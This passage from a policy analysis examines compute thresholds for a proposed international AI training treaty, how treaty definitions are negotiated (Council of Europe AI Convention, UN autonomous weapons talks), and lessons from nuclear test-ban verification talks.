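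They write that "nobody knows" how high a compute threshold would be too high, because it isn't known how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or a model that can do AI research without human help.

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular real-world ability, so they don't show where to set a compute threshold. Someone would have to connect loss to a benchmark, and then show that the benchmark measures the ability that matters. Scaling laws are also based on fixed training methods and data, but both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks predictions might become reliable during a halt, once research had stopped, but negotiators would need to set the threshold before then.

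MIRI also argues that the best models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. It notes that AI companies have said they can't rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and that OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI's staff compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. They want to err on the side of caution because so much is uncertain and so much is at stake.

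The comparison to braking a car supports stopping at today's level better than it supports going back, because braking doesn't reverse the car. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP is at least a hundred times below the compute used to train Grok 3. MIRI proposes going lower because its staff imagined the treaty taking effect in one to two years, and by then developers would get more capability from the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for a limit below the current maximum, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

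States can't scrap AI models in the same way. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 operations, and anyone could download many of them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone. MIRI's draft therefore lets people keep using existing models but limits how far anyone can improve them, using the separate post-training threshold of 10^23 operations.

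Article IV's limit of 10^23 operations for post-training would be tight. DeepSeek's R1 used about 4 × 10^24 operations in total, and by one estimate about 20% of them, or 8 × 10^23, came after pre-training. If DeepSeek had built its base model before the treaty and turned it into R1 afterwards, it would have used eight times the limit. But Article IV applies the limit to each post-training run and doesn't say whether successive runs on the same model add up. A company could argue that ten runs of 9 × 10^22 were all lawful, so the drafters would do better to limit the cumulative total.

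For a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show the treaty's technical body its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. These runs are called "monitored", but the requirement is much closer to a licence. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, which is meant to keep out newly discovered methods. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. MIRI chose that figure partly so that hobbyists wouldn't break the rules by accident, since sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach it.

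MIRI calls these choices a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 operations aren't enough to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty begins, and that 10^22 won't be enough even with methods people discover later in breach of the treaty's research rules.

The draft also depends on existing models being safe enough to keep running. Barnett, who was among those who worked on the draft, still assumed this in August 2026. But he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a more dangerous successor, and AI companies are trying hard to make such models. Once one exists, a ban on training isn't enough. States would have to monitor small clusters too, because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

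### The effect of algorithmic progress

As training methods and data improve, the compute needed for a given capability falls by some factor r each year, and a threshold meant to stop that capability must fall with it:

threshold after t years = original threshold ÷ r^t

Barnett gives estimates of r from 3 to 60. Scher and colleagues use the lowest, which comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI has since put the figure at about 6, and Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft, has estimated 16 to 60. The table applies each rate to a threshold of 10^24. The last column shows how long it would take for a capability that needs 10^27 operations today to need only 10^24.

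| Yearly reduction | Threshold after one year | Threshold after two years | Time to fall from 10^27 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^22 | 3.9 × 10^21 | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 1.7 years |

With progress of 16 times a year or faster, a run that had needed 10^24 operations would fit below MIRI's monitored threshold of 10^22 within two years, and nobody would have to declare it. The highest and lowest bans in the drafts differ by a factor of a thousand, equal to between two and six years of progress at the rates in the last column.

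The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. The 2024 study measured how much compute language models from 2012 to 2023 needed to reach a given accuracy in predicting text. Newer estimates rely on benchmark scores, which also reflect better data and post-training. The highest figures describe how little compute a developer needs to match what a leading model did a year earlier. Catching up in this way is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because the follower can learn from the leader's outputs.

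The rate of catching up matters more for a treaty, since the worry is that someone will later reach a known dangerous capability with little compute. However, a factor of 60 a year is probably too high if the treaty worked, because developers who are catching up would have no new leading models to learn from and the research rules would slow them further. The estimate also comes from an organisation that wants low thresholds, although that doesn't make it wrong.

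If the high estimates are right, MIRI's threshold is less cautious than it appears. Suppose the treaty takes two years to come into force. If efficiency triples each year, a training run of 10^24 operations would then be equivalent to one of 9 × 10^24 today, roughly twice the compute of DeepSeek-R1. If efficiency grows 60-fold each year, the same run would be equivalent to 3.6 × 10^27, more than Aguirre's ban allows now.

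The limit on unmonitored hardware would have to shrink as well. A limit of sixteen H100s today would have to fall to fewer than two after two years at a rate of 3 times a year, and to less than half of one at 6 times. Scher and colleagues warn that if this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that states could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

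Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the model design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute required about sevenfold, which equals nearly two years of progress at the slowest rate. Even if a treaty scheduled regular reductions in its threshold, they could come too late for the next such discovery.

This is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training, though the draft concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Barnett thinks some restriction on research is necessary if governments want to hold AI back for more than a few months. To check compliance, states would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, which makes checking compliance more feasible than it sounds, but it gets much harder if AI systems can do the research themselves.

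### Low thresholds and enforcement

Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold, but a high threshold is easier to enforce because fewer developers can afford to cross it. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) estimates that the chips for a training run would cost about $10 million at 10^25 operations and $104 million at 10^26, with an allowance for bugs and failures. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^27 would cost about $1 billion, which few companies can spend, and a run of 10^24 would cost about $1 million, which many universities and start-ups could afford.

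Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: making sure monitored chips are used within the rules, tracking newly made chips, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the first two to remain feasible as thresholds fall, because inspectors can check a monitored chip whatever the threshold is, and only a few companies can make advanced chips. Finding undeclared chips fails at lower thresholds because small facilities are more numerous and harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. They cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw enough power for 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw enough for 100.

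According to one analysis of public information, outsiders can mostly find a facility of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if its owner isn't trying to hide it, but detection gets much worse below that size. If the owner is trying to hide it, a facility of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents might go undetected. The 10,000 figure comes from that analysis alone, and intelligence agencies may do better.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about eight years to reach 10^27 operations, ten months to reach 10^26, a month to reach 10^25 and three days to reach 10^24. States could therefore enforce a ban at 10^27 fairly well by finding only the largest facilities, but to enforce one at 10^24 they would have to find clusters far smaller than anyone can now detect reliably.

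MIRI's staff agree that 100,000 chips are much easier to notice than 1,000, but they gave this little weight when choosing the thresholds. They rely instead on making violations slow. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, assuming 8-bit numbers and half of peak speed. Even so, the staff admit that states probably can't reliably enforce the sixteen-chip limit.

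Chips that measured and limited their own use would make it matter less how high the threshold is set. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose several such devices. They think developers could add a licensing system to existing chips through a software update within a year, though a determined state could probably tamper with it. Tamper-proof limits would take several years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise finds that the international proposals in general depend on mechanisms that aren't yet good enough for governance. Better chips also wouldn't reveal old ones that a state had failed to declare.

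### The case for a higher threshold, or for none

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre concedes that his cap "might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems", but argues that it could probably prevent runaway superintelligence. That is a reasonable trade if the rules below the cap work, because a limit that binds a few giant companies is easier to agree on and enforce. But the cap has to come down as methods improve. If methods become 6 times more efficient each year, his threshold of 10^27 would need to fall below 3 × 10^25 after two years to stop equally capable models. The lower cap would bind more companies and so be harder to enforce.

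Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge that their treaty, with its low threshold, would also mean giving up beneficial AI, surrendering the American lead, and hurting industry and financial markets. They accept these losses because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. A government that put the chance at one in ten thousand could read the same evidence and prefer a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, or oppose a ban altogether.

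Some developers reject compute thresholds at any level. Cohere wrote in 2024 that more training compute "does not necessarily equate to increased risk". Cohere trains models, so it has a stake in the question, and it was objecting to rules that only required reporting and scrutiny. The objection is stronger against a ban. MIRI's partial reply is that compute tracks capability better when methods and data stop improving, as they would under its proposed treaty. This reply depends on the treaty's research restrictions stopping those improvements.

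*How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for American rules from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests several limits on companies, including one that would let them use only models at least nine months old for AI research. It calls these options "imperfect proxies" for lowering risk and prefers to regulate risk directly, by setting a maximum level judged by independent assessors, though it says this needs more preparation. Under a treaty, the United States and China would first have to find assessors whom both trusted to judge each other's companies.

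## Who writes the definitions in a treaty negotiation

The treaty drafts with exact thresholds come from outside government. One of them, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, and sets the same training limits as MIRI's own draft. Its writers admit they aren't policymakers or experts in international law. They call their thresholds guesses and expect states and specialists to draft the real treaty.

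In a real negotiation, government delegates would write the definitions, as they have in two negotiations on AI. The Council of Europe finished a treaty on AI and human rights in 2024, and delegates to UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons agreed on a description of such weapons in September 2026. Neither text covers training compute, but in both cases governments that disagreed about regulation had to define the technology together.

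### The stages of drafting

A negotiation starts with a mandate, in which an existing body decides what the negotiators may produce. The body's members write the mandate, and if they decide by consensus, any one of them can block it. In the UN weapons talks, the group was to produce "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the agenda reproduced in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group could therefore describe autonomous weapons but not negotiate a treaty about them. Delegates also need instructions from home. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews with participants, reports that European Commission officials deliberately slowed the Council of Europe talks until EU governments gave them a mandate in November 2022.

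The secretariat, the chair or an interested state usually then writes a first draft, often called a zero draft. Governments have little reason to block it, since it commits them to nothing. It still has influence because delegations spend the following months amending its wording instead of writing their own.

The chair often takes over the drafting from there. In 2024, the chair of the weapons talks, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined states' proposals into a "rolling text", which he revised until September 2026. He described the process to the preparatory committee for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A chair can't force delegations to accept a text but can choose which proposals they discuss. On the second-to-last day of the talks, In den Bosch deleted a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring illegal autonomous weapons.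 Some delegations wouldn't accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties states already had.

Delegations put square brackets around words they haven't accepted, or around rival versions of a clause. Any delegation can ask for brackets, and under a consensus rule the brackets stay until everyone agrees to remove them. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's text of December 2025, began its description of an autonomous weapon with bracketed words that would limit the description to the convention under which the talks were taking place. The states hadn't yet agreed on that limit.

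When delegates disagree over a term, the chair may send it to a small group or an informal meeting. The few delegates who attend write the compromise. Other states can still reject it when it returns to the full meeting, but that would reopen a bargain that the most interested states have already made.

Expert working groups deal with questions that diplomats can't answer, and a compute treaty would raise many of them. The *Tentative Draft*, for example, can treat separate machines as one cluster if their connections carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, and few diplomats could judge whether that is the right number. Experts may write such a clause, but delegations decide whether to accept it. Despite its name, the UN's Group of Governmental Experts is a meeting of state delegations, each of which can block its report.

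Lawyers and translators then check that each term has one meaning throughout and that the different language versions agree. They aren't supposed to change the substance, although a state can use this stage to raise a real disagreement about a word. A compute threshold is easier to translate, because 10^26 is the same in English and Chinese while "frontier model" may not be. Other bodies may also comment. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* records that the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly gave its opinion in April 2024, after the negotiators had finished. The Assembly could advise the governments but couldn't block the treaty.

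The last stage is adoption, by consensus or by vote. A single state can block a text that requires consensus. If the text is put to a vote instead, a state that is outvoted can still refuse to join the treaty.

### Why definitions come late, and how they narrow a treaty

A government can't judge a definition until it knows what the treaty will require of the things defined. It might accept a threshold of 10^25 operations for a duty to report but reject it for a ban. Delegations therefore tend to leave definitions open while they bargain over the duties. The rolling text made this explicit with a rule that no part of it had reached consensus until every part had, so a state that agreed to a definition in March could withdraw its agreement in September.

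States can also argue over a definition to delay negotiations. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, a report for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, wondered whether some states were prolonging an argument over the word "lethal" to keep treaty negotiations from starting. She couldn't prove this, and she acknowledged that some of them might have had real technical concerns.

A definition can exclude as much from a treaty as an exemption can, and it attracts less notice. Suppose a treaty bans very large training runs but exempts national security. Other states can see the exemption and demand conditions in return, such as a promise to report exempt runs. If the treaty instead defines a frontier model as one "offered to the public", it also excludes military models, but no conditions apply to them because the treaty doesn't mention them.

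A definition can also make a treaty stricter. The *Tentative Draft* sets the limit for post-training at a tenth of the limit for other training, and it defines any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. The lower limit therefore applies to every existing model.

### The Council of Europe's Framework Convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It began its work on AI with a committee that met from 2019 to 2021 and included state representatives, other international organisations, companies, academics and civil society groups. Only member states could take decisions, but civil society observers attended every meeting, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*. The committee surveyed existing guidelines, looked at national efforts in Israel, Japan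 and Mexico, and consulted more than 200 participants. Its final report in December 2021 set out the elements from which negotiators later built the treaty.

A new committee began negotiating in 2022. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) lists the participating governments as the Council of Europe's 46 members, the EU and 11 non-members, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Companies, civil society groups and academics took part as observers, but the drafting moved to a group open only to states.

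Accounts differ on how that happened. Officials told Hoxtell that a closed group would work faster and let governments speak more candidly, since their positions had been leaking. Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for a closed group so that countries' positions would not become public. According to Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence zero draft*, Euractiv's anonymous sources said the committee had never formally decided the matter and the secretariat had entered the American proposal in the minutes as if it had. A later list of the committee's decisions, quoted in CAIDP's *The CoE Convention on AI*, refers to a decision at its second plenary meeting, but this can't settle the question because Euractiv's sources were disputing the official record.

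In January 2023, observers asked to join the drafting sessions, and the chair refused. They could comment on the drafts they received but had little time to do so. They also couldn't easily consult their own members, because the drafting group's papers were confidential.

The definition of an AI system was one of the easier questions. Companies wanted a clear and narrow definition in line with the OECD's, mainly to avoid conflicting duties under the new treaty, the OECD's AI principles and the EU's AI Act, which was going through the legislature at the same time. Hoxtell found that most state negotiators shared these priorities. The OECD has 38 mostly wealthy member countries, and ten other states and the EU have also adopted its AI principles. It revised its definition in November 2023, four months before the talks ended, and the Convention uses nearly the same wording. The Convention's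 definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

The OECD and its experts had therefore done most of the work on this definition before the delegations adopted it. Companies got roughly the wording they wanted without joining the drafting group. Negotiators on a compute treaty might similarly take a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations from existing law. The Spanish drafters of the EU's rules probably took their number from the US government. But a definition written for one purpose, such as reporting, may not suit another, such as a ban.

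The Convention's definition is broad, although the companies wanted a narrow one. It has no minimum size or ability, so it can cover a bank's credit-scoring model as well as the largest language models. Negotiators instead narrowed the treaty in its clauses on companies and national security.

The EU wanted the Convention's duties to apply to private companies unless a state opted out. The United States said from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, because Congress was still debating what to require of companies. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position, and it mostly prevailed. The Convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them, and each state decides whether and how to apply the duties to other companies. The European Commission did secure a requirement that states declare their choice when they ratify. The same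 compromise would leave a compute treaty with very little to regulate, since private companies carry out nearly all the largest known training runs.

The two sides swapped roles on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, couldn't join without accepting limits on their security services. The Commission couldn't agree, because EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act and left it out of the Commission's negotiating mandate. Article 3 therefore excludes it. Civil society groups secured wording that the excluded activities should still respect international law and democratic institutions. States can attach such a condition to an exemption, but it would have had no place in the treaty if a definition had excluded national security instead.

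Civil society groups argued that most risks to human rights come from the way companies design and use AI, and that leaving companies out would make the treaty symbolic. Governments heard this argument but rejected it. EU members had little to lose from a weak convention because they would have to follow the AI Act in any case, and many of them preferred a treaty that more countries would join. Outside groups had more success with matters that threatened no government's position, such as the duty in Article 16 to assess the impact of AI systems on human rights.

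The Convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. China took no part in the negotiations, so they offer little evidence about whether the United States and China could agree on a definition.

### The autonomous weapons talks

The UN talks include the United States, Russia and China. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. From 2024 to 2026 delegations held 30 days of formal meetings and many informal ones, and spent much of that time on how to define an autonomous weapon.

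The version of the rolling text discussed in September 2025 described a system that can "select and engage a target" without a human user intervening. Some delegations wanted to restore the word "identify" from earlier drafts. Varella reports that researchers from the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security and the University of Utrecht pointed out that some delegations used the word to mean recognising an object that matches a target profile, while others used it to mean creating the profile.

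Operators might load a drone with images of a certain kind of tank and send it to search for matches. The drone meets the description of an autonomous weapon if "identify" means recognising a target, but not if it means creating the target profile, because the operators did that. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned that the second reading would exclude many autonomous weapons, and it drafted a clause to explain the word. By December, the rolling text included "identify" but added that a system still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets, which covers the drone under either reading.

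The argument over "lethal" had lasted a decade. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel were among the states that wanted to keep the word. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Switzerland and others wanted to remove it, because the law of war doesn't classify weapons by whether they kill and because autonomous weapons can also injure people or destroy objects. In den Bosch kept the word but added that a system still counts if it can be used without killing anyone. The states that wanted "lethal" still had it in the text, but it no longer excluded very much.

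France argued for a wide description. Including a weapon in it would not make that weapon illegal, since a separate part of the text dealt with prohibitions. An AI treaty with a low threshold for reporting and a higher one for a ban would work the same way, and governments would have less reason to fight over the definition of "frontier model".

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) for the last session in August 2026, the ICRC called the description in the draft report workable and asked states not to narrow it. It also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Earlier versions of the chair's text had included that limit on targets.

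The description was among the last things the group settled. In den Bosch circulated new suggestions for it on the first day of the session, according to the UN disarmament office's meeting page (UNODA, 2026). On Thursday he asked delegations not to discuss it yet because he was still thinking about it, and he moved the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting that night. On the last evening he showed the text on a screen and read out how the group understood it. An automatic UN transcript records what he said.

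He said the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them. The choice matters for a weapon such as an air-defence gun that soldiers normally control but that also has a fully automatic mode. That mode is enough to bring the gun under a definition based on capability, whereas its owner could argue that a definition based on purpose excludes it because the designers meant it for human control.

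He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which seems to limit the description. It means a group that the people planning the attack have picked themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that could attack only the column of tanks its operators had chosen would apparently not be covered. One that could search an area for any tank would be covered, because the system itself would choose among the tanks. The definition decides which weapons the rest of the text applies to, and part of its meaning comes from a statement the chair read aloud.

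At the same meeting, Türkiye stated for the record that it could join the consensus because the text created no new legal duties, and that it didn't want the group's work to become a basis for a binding treaty. It also said nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. The governments that agreed on the description therefore didn't all want to regulate what it described.

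In den Bosch then suspended the meeting and stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline. This is probably why he later dated the adoption Friday 4 September, while Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

The final text was weaker than the draft. Human Rights Watch said that Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text no longer referred to design, development or ethical considerations. It also dropped the requirements that systems be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, which the ICRC had called essential less than two weeks earlier. In den Bosch had tried to save those requirements by adding explanations, after some delegations objected that the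 terms had no agreed meaning in the law of war. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the US delegation wanted flexibility on human judgment in particular.

Experts had plenty of access to these talks. The ICRC supplied wording, and 42 states said in a joint paper (United Nations, 2025) that the text had benefited from the insights of the ICRC and non-governmental organisations. The UN's disarmament research institute ran morning workshops during the final session, where delegates worked through realistic scenarios. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair also presented his changes to observers, including civil society groups, in January 2026. At the Council of Europe, such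 groups had struggled to obtain drafts in time. Experts could show delegations what "identify" would exclude, and delegations used that advice, but experts had no power to keep a clause in the text. When a few governments objected to predictability and traceability, which are among the more technical requirements in the draft, the technical case for these requirements didn't matter much.

### The consensus rule and the November 2026 decision

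The report went to the CCW's review conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November. By then 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate binding rules, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. The conference instead agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported.

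The verb "elaborate" was a compromise. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports the conference's president as saying that some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The article gives the replacement as "develop", probably because of translation, since it relies on a Swiss broadcaster. The group of experts may now write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

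Campaigners blame the consensus rule. Just before the conference, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch accused some states of "weaponizing" the rule to prevent progress (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). A vote would very likely have had a different result. In October, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a vote of a General Assembly committee, which decides by majority. States that want a treaty can also negotiate one outside the CCW, as supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did.

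But winning a vote wouldn't have made the United States or Russia accept the treaty. Russia told the preparatory committee in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to keep humans in control. Supporters of a weapons ban may still think a treaty worthwhile without the main producers, since it could stigmatise the weapons. A treaty on AI training would be less useful without the United States or China, because companies there could go on training models above the threshold. Those two governments would therefore have an effective veto over the definition of "frontier model" whatever the voting rule.

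The description of an autonomous weapon may also change again before 2028. The December 2025 text allowed states to modify it later and to exclude "certain types of systems", and Türkiye cited a clause in the September text that leaves room for future understandings. Governments that lost the argument over purpose and primary function can therefore raise it again, knowing what duties would apply to the weapons covered.

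## What technical experts did in earlier negotiations

In earlier negotiations on nuclear tests, plutonium, cluster bombs and hacking tools, experts and governments often divided the work much as they did in the autonomous weapons talks. Experts established what they could measure and how large the error was, and governments decided how much error to accept. But scientists sometimes made political decisions too, and governments sometimes picked them for their political views.

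### The 1958 Conference of Experts

In the 1950s the United States wouldn't accept a ban on nuclear tests without a way to detect cheating, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists study detection before diplomats negotiated. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that a ban was a political matter, but he agreed, and experts from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958.

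The experts had to decide whether a network of instruments could detect and identify nuclear explosions. Underground tests were the hardest to identify because earthquakes also send seismic waves through the ground. An explosion pushes outward, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it first moves down at some stations. The Western scientists wanted a clear reading of this first movement from at least five stations. The only underground nuclear test they could learn from was Rainier, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons (1,700 tons of TNT).

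Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, released by the CIA, describes how the experts settled on the size of the monitoring network. The Western delegation calculated that identifying one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 stations, while the Soviet delegation proposed 100. The Western side then suggested designing the network for five kilotons, which needed 160 to 170 stations by Western criteria and 130 by Soviet ones. The Soviet scientists accepted the Western figure. The network would identify at least 90% of five-kiloton events, leaving 20 to 100 a year for inspectors to investigate on the ground.

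The scientists decided how large a secret test the network might miss when they moved from one kiloton to five. They couldn't determine from seismology whether a hidden five-kiloton test was tolerable, so they were making a political choice at a conference that Western governments insisted was purely technical. The Soviet Union also made political concessions through the scientists, who agreed to foreign observers on flights that collected air samples over Soviet territory, to between 15 and 20 control posts inside the country, and to the principle of inspection. The report left open who would decide when to inspect.

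Scoville also doubted that the Soviet Union planned to cheat, because its delegation had pressed for a network sensitive to one kiloton. He predicted that the Soviets would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk being caught violating it, and in 1961 they openly resumed testing.

The United States considered its delegates' politics when choosing them. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Barth describes Ernest Lawrence as an opponent of a ban, Robert Bacher as a moderate supporter, and James Fisk, the chairman, as neutral. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat.

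### The dispute over new data

In October 1958 the United States held more underground tests, called Hardtack II. The following January, its negotiators announced that the Geneva network would reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions; the experts had estimated 20 to 100. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300.

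Soviet and American scientists met again in November 1959 to discuss the new data. To estimate the size of a test from its seismic waves, they needed a formula relating magnitude (the strength of the waves) to yield (the energy of the explosion, in kilotons). They proposed different ones:

American: magnitude = 3.65 + log(yield)

Soviet: magnitude = 4.2 + 2/3 × log(yield)

For a one-kiloton explosion, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so this small difference led to very different estimates of how many earthquakes a year exceeded such an explosion in magnitude. The Americans estimated 25,000, and the Soviet scientists eventually estimated 3,000. The Soviet side had left out readings taken between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion, where a layer deep in the Earth weakens the waves. The Americans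 said that excluding valid readings was a statistical trick.

Barth found that each scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about a ban. Hans Bethe, who supported a ban, and Latter, who opposed it, both defended the cavity theory. Barth found no instruction to the Americans to emphasise disagreement, and no evidence that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. The data were scattered enough for both delegations to hold their positions honestly.

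Later measurements put the answer between the two. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) quotes a 1981 formula that gives 3.92 for a typical one-kiloton test in Nevada. Romney's earthquake estimate was much further off. He had expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China to resemble five-kiloton explosions, but by the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero. When governments were deciding how much error to accept, the experts' estimate of that error was wrong. An American panel had warned in 1959 that the nuclear data came from a small sample (State Department, *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*).

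The uncertainty also affected an early attempt at a threshold. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, and the Soviet Union accepted the figure in March but not the accompanying inspections. Magnitude was attractive because instruments could measure it from abroad. American experts thought 4.75 corresponded to about 20 kilotons. According to Richards and Zavales, it actually corresponded to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, where seismic waves weakened less underground. The limit would therefore have allowed American tests four times as large as Soviet ones. A compute threshold would be similarly unequal if one country's developers got more capability from each operation than another's.

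### Three inspections or seven

The two governments also argued over how many suspicious events inspectors could visit each year. In 1960 the United States asked for about 20 inspections on Soviet territory. Richards and Zavales say this was 30% of the events that instruments couldn't identify, while *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) gives 20%. Seismologists estimated the number of events, and officials decided what share of them inspectors would have to visit to deter cheating.

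The Soviet Union offered three inspections and withdrew the offer in late 1961. A year later, it offered two or three again. By then, better records had cut the expected number of unidentified Soviet events above magnitude 4.75 to 10 to 15 a year. Inspecting 20% to 30% of these would have required two to five inspections, close to the Soviet offer. However, the United States had dropped the 4.75 threshold and wanted to ban all underground tests. Smaller earthquakes are more numerous, so it had a reason to ask for more inspections.

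The confusion grew in late 1962, when the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, informally discussed the number of inspections with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* says the Soviet side understood him to be offering two to four, and Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy accepting that number. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten, and his aide confirmed it.

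In February 1963 the United States reduced its demand to seven inspections, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, and the Soviet Union again said two or three. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy would have considered six or even five. Private talks that January had also left a gap between seven and three, over the number of automatic seismic stations.

An article in War on the Rocks draws a lesson for AI training agreements from the dispute over the number of inspections. It argues that technical experts supplied neither side's number, and that each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. That is mostly right. In the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the Soviet diplomat Kuznetsov rejects the idea of a scientific basis for the number. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was, and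 Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. But the American number started from a seismological estimate, and better science brought it down from 20, though it couldn't overcome Khrushchev's resistance to letting inspectors in.

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and had no verification system. It did not ban underground tests, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades. According to Richards and Zavales, by the end of the 1960s seismologists had the monitoring capability that the United States had wanted in 1963.

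### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a limit on the size of underground weapons tests. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that it included two university geophysicists who represented no government agency. He says their independent view sometimes corrected mistaken official positions. Scientists from both sides argued at a blackboard during formal meetings. They agreed to exchange the geology of their test sites and the yields of some past explosions, so that each side could calibrate its instruments.

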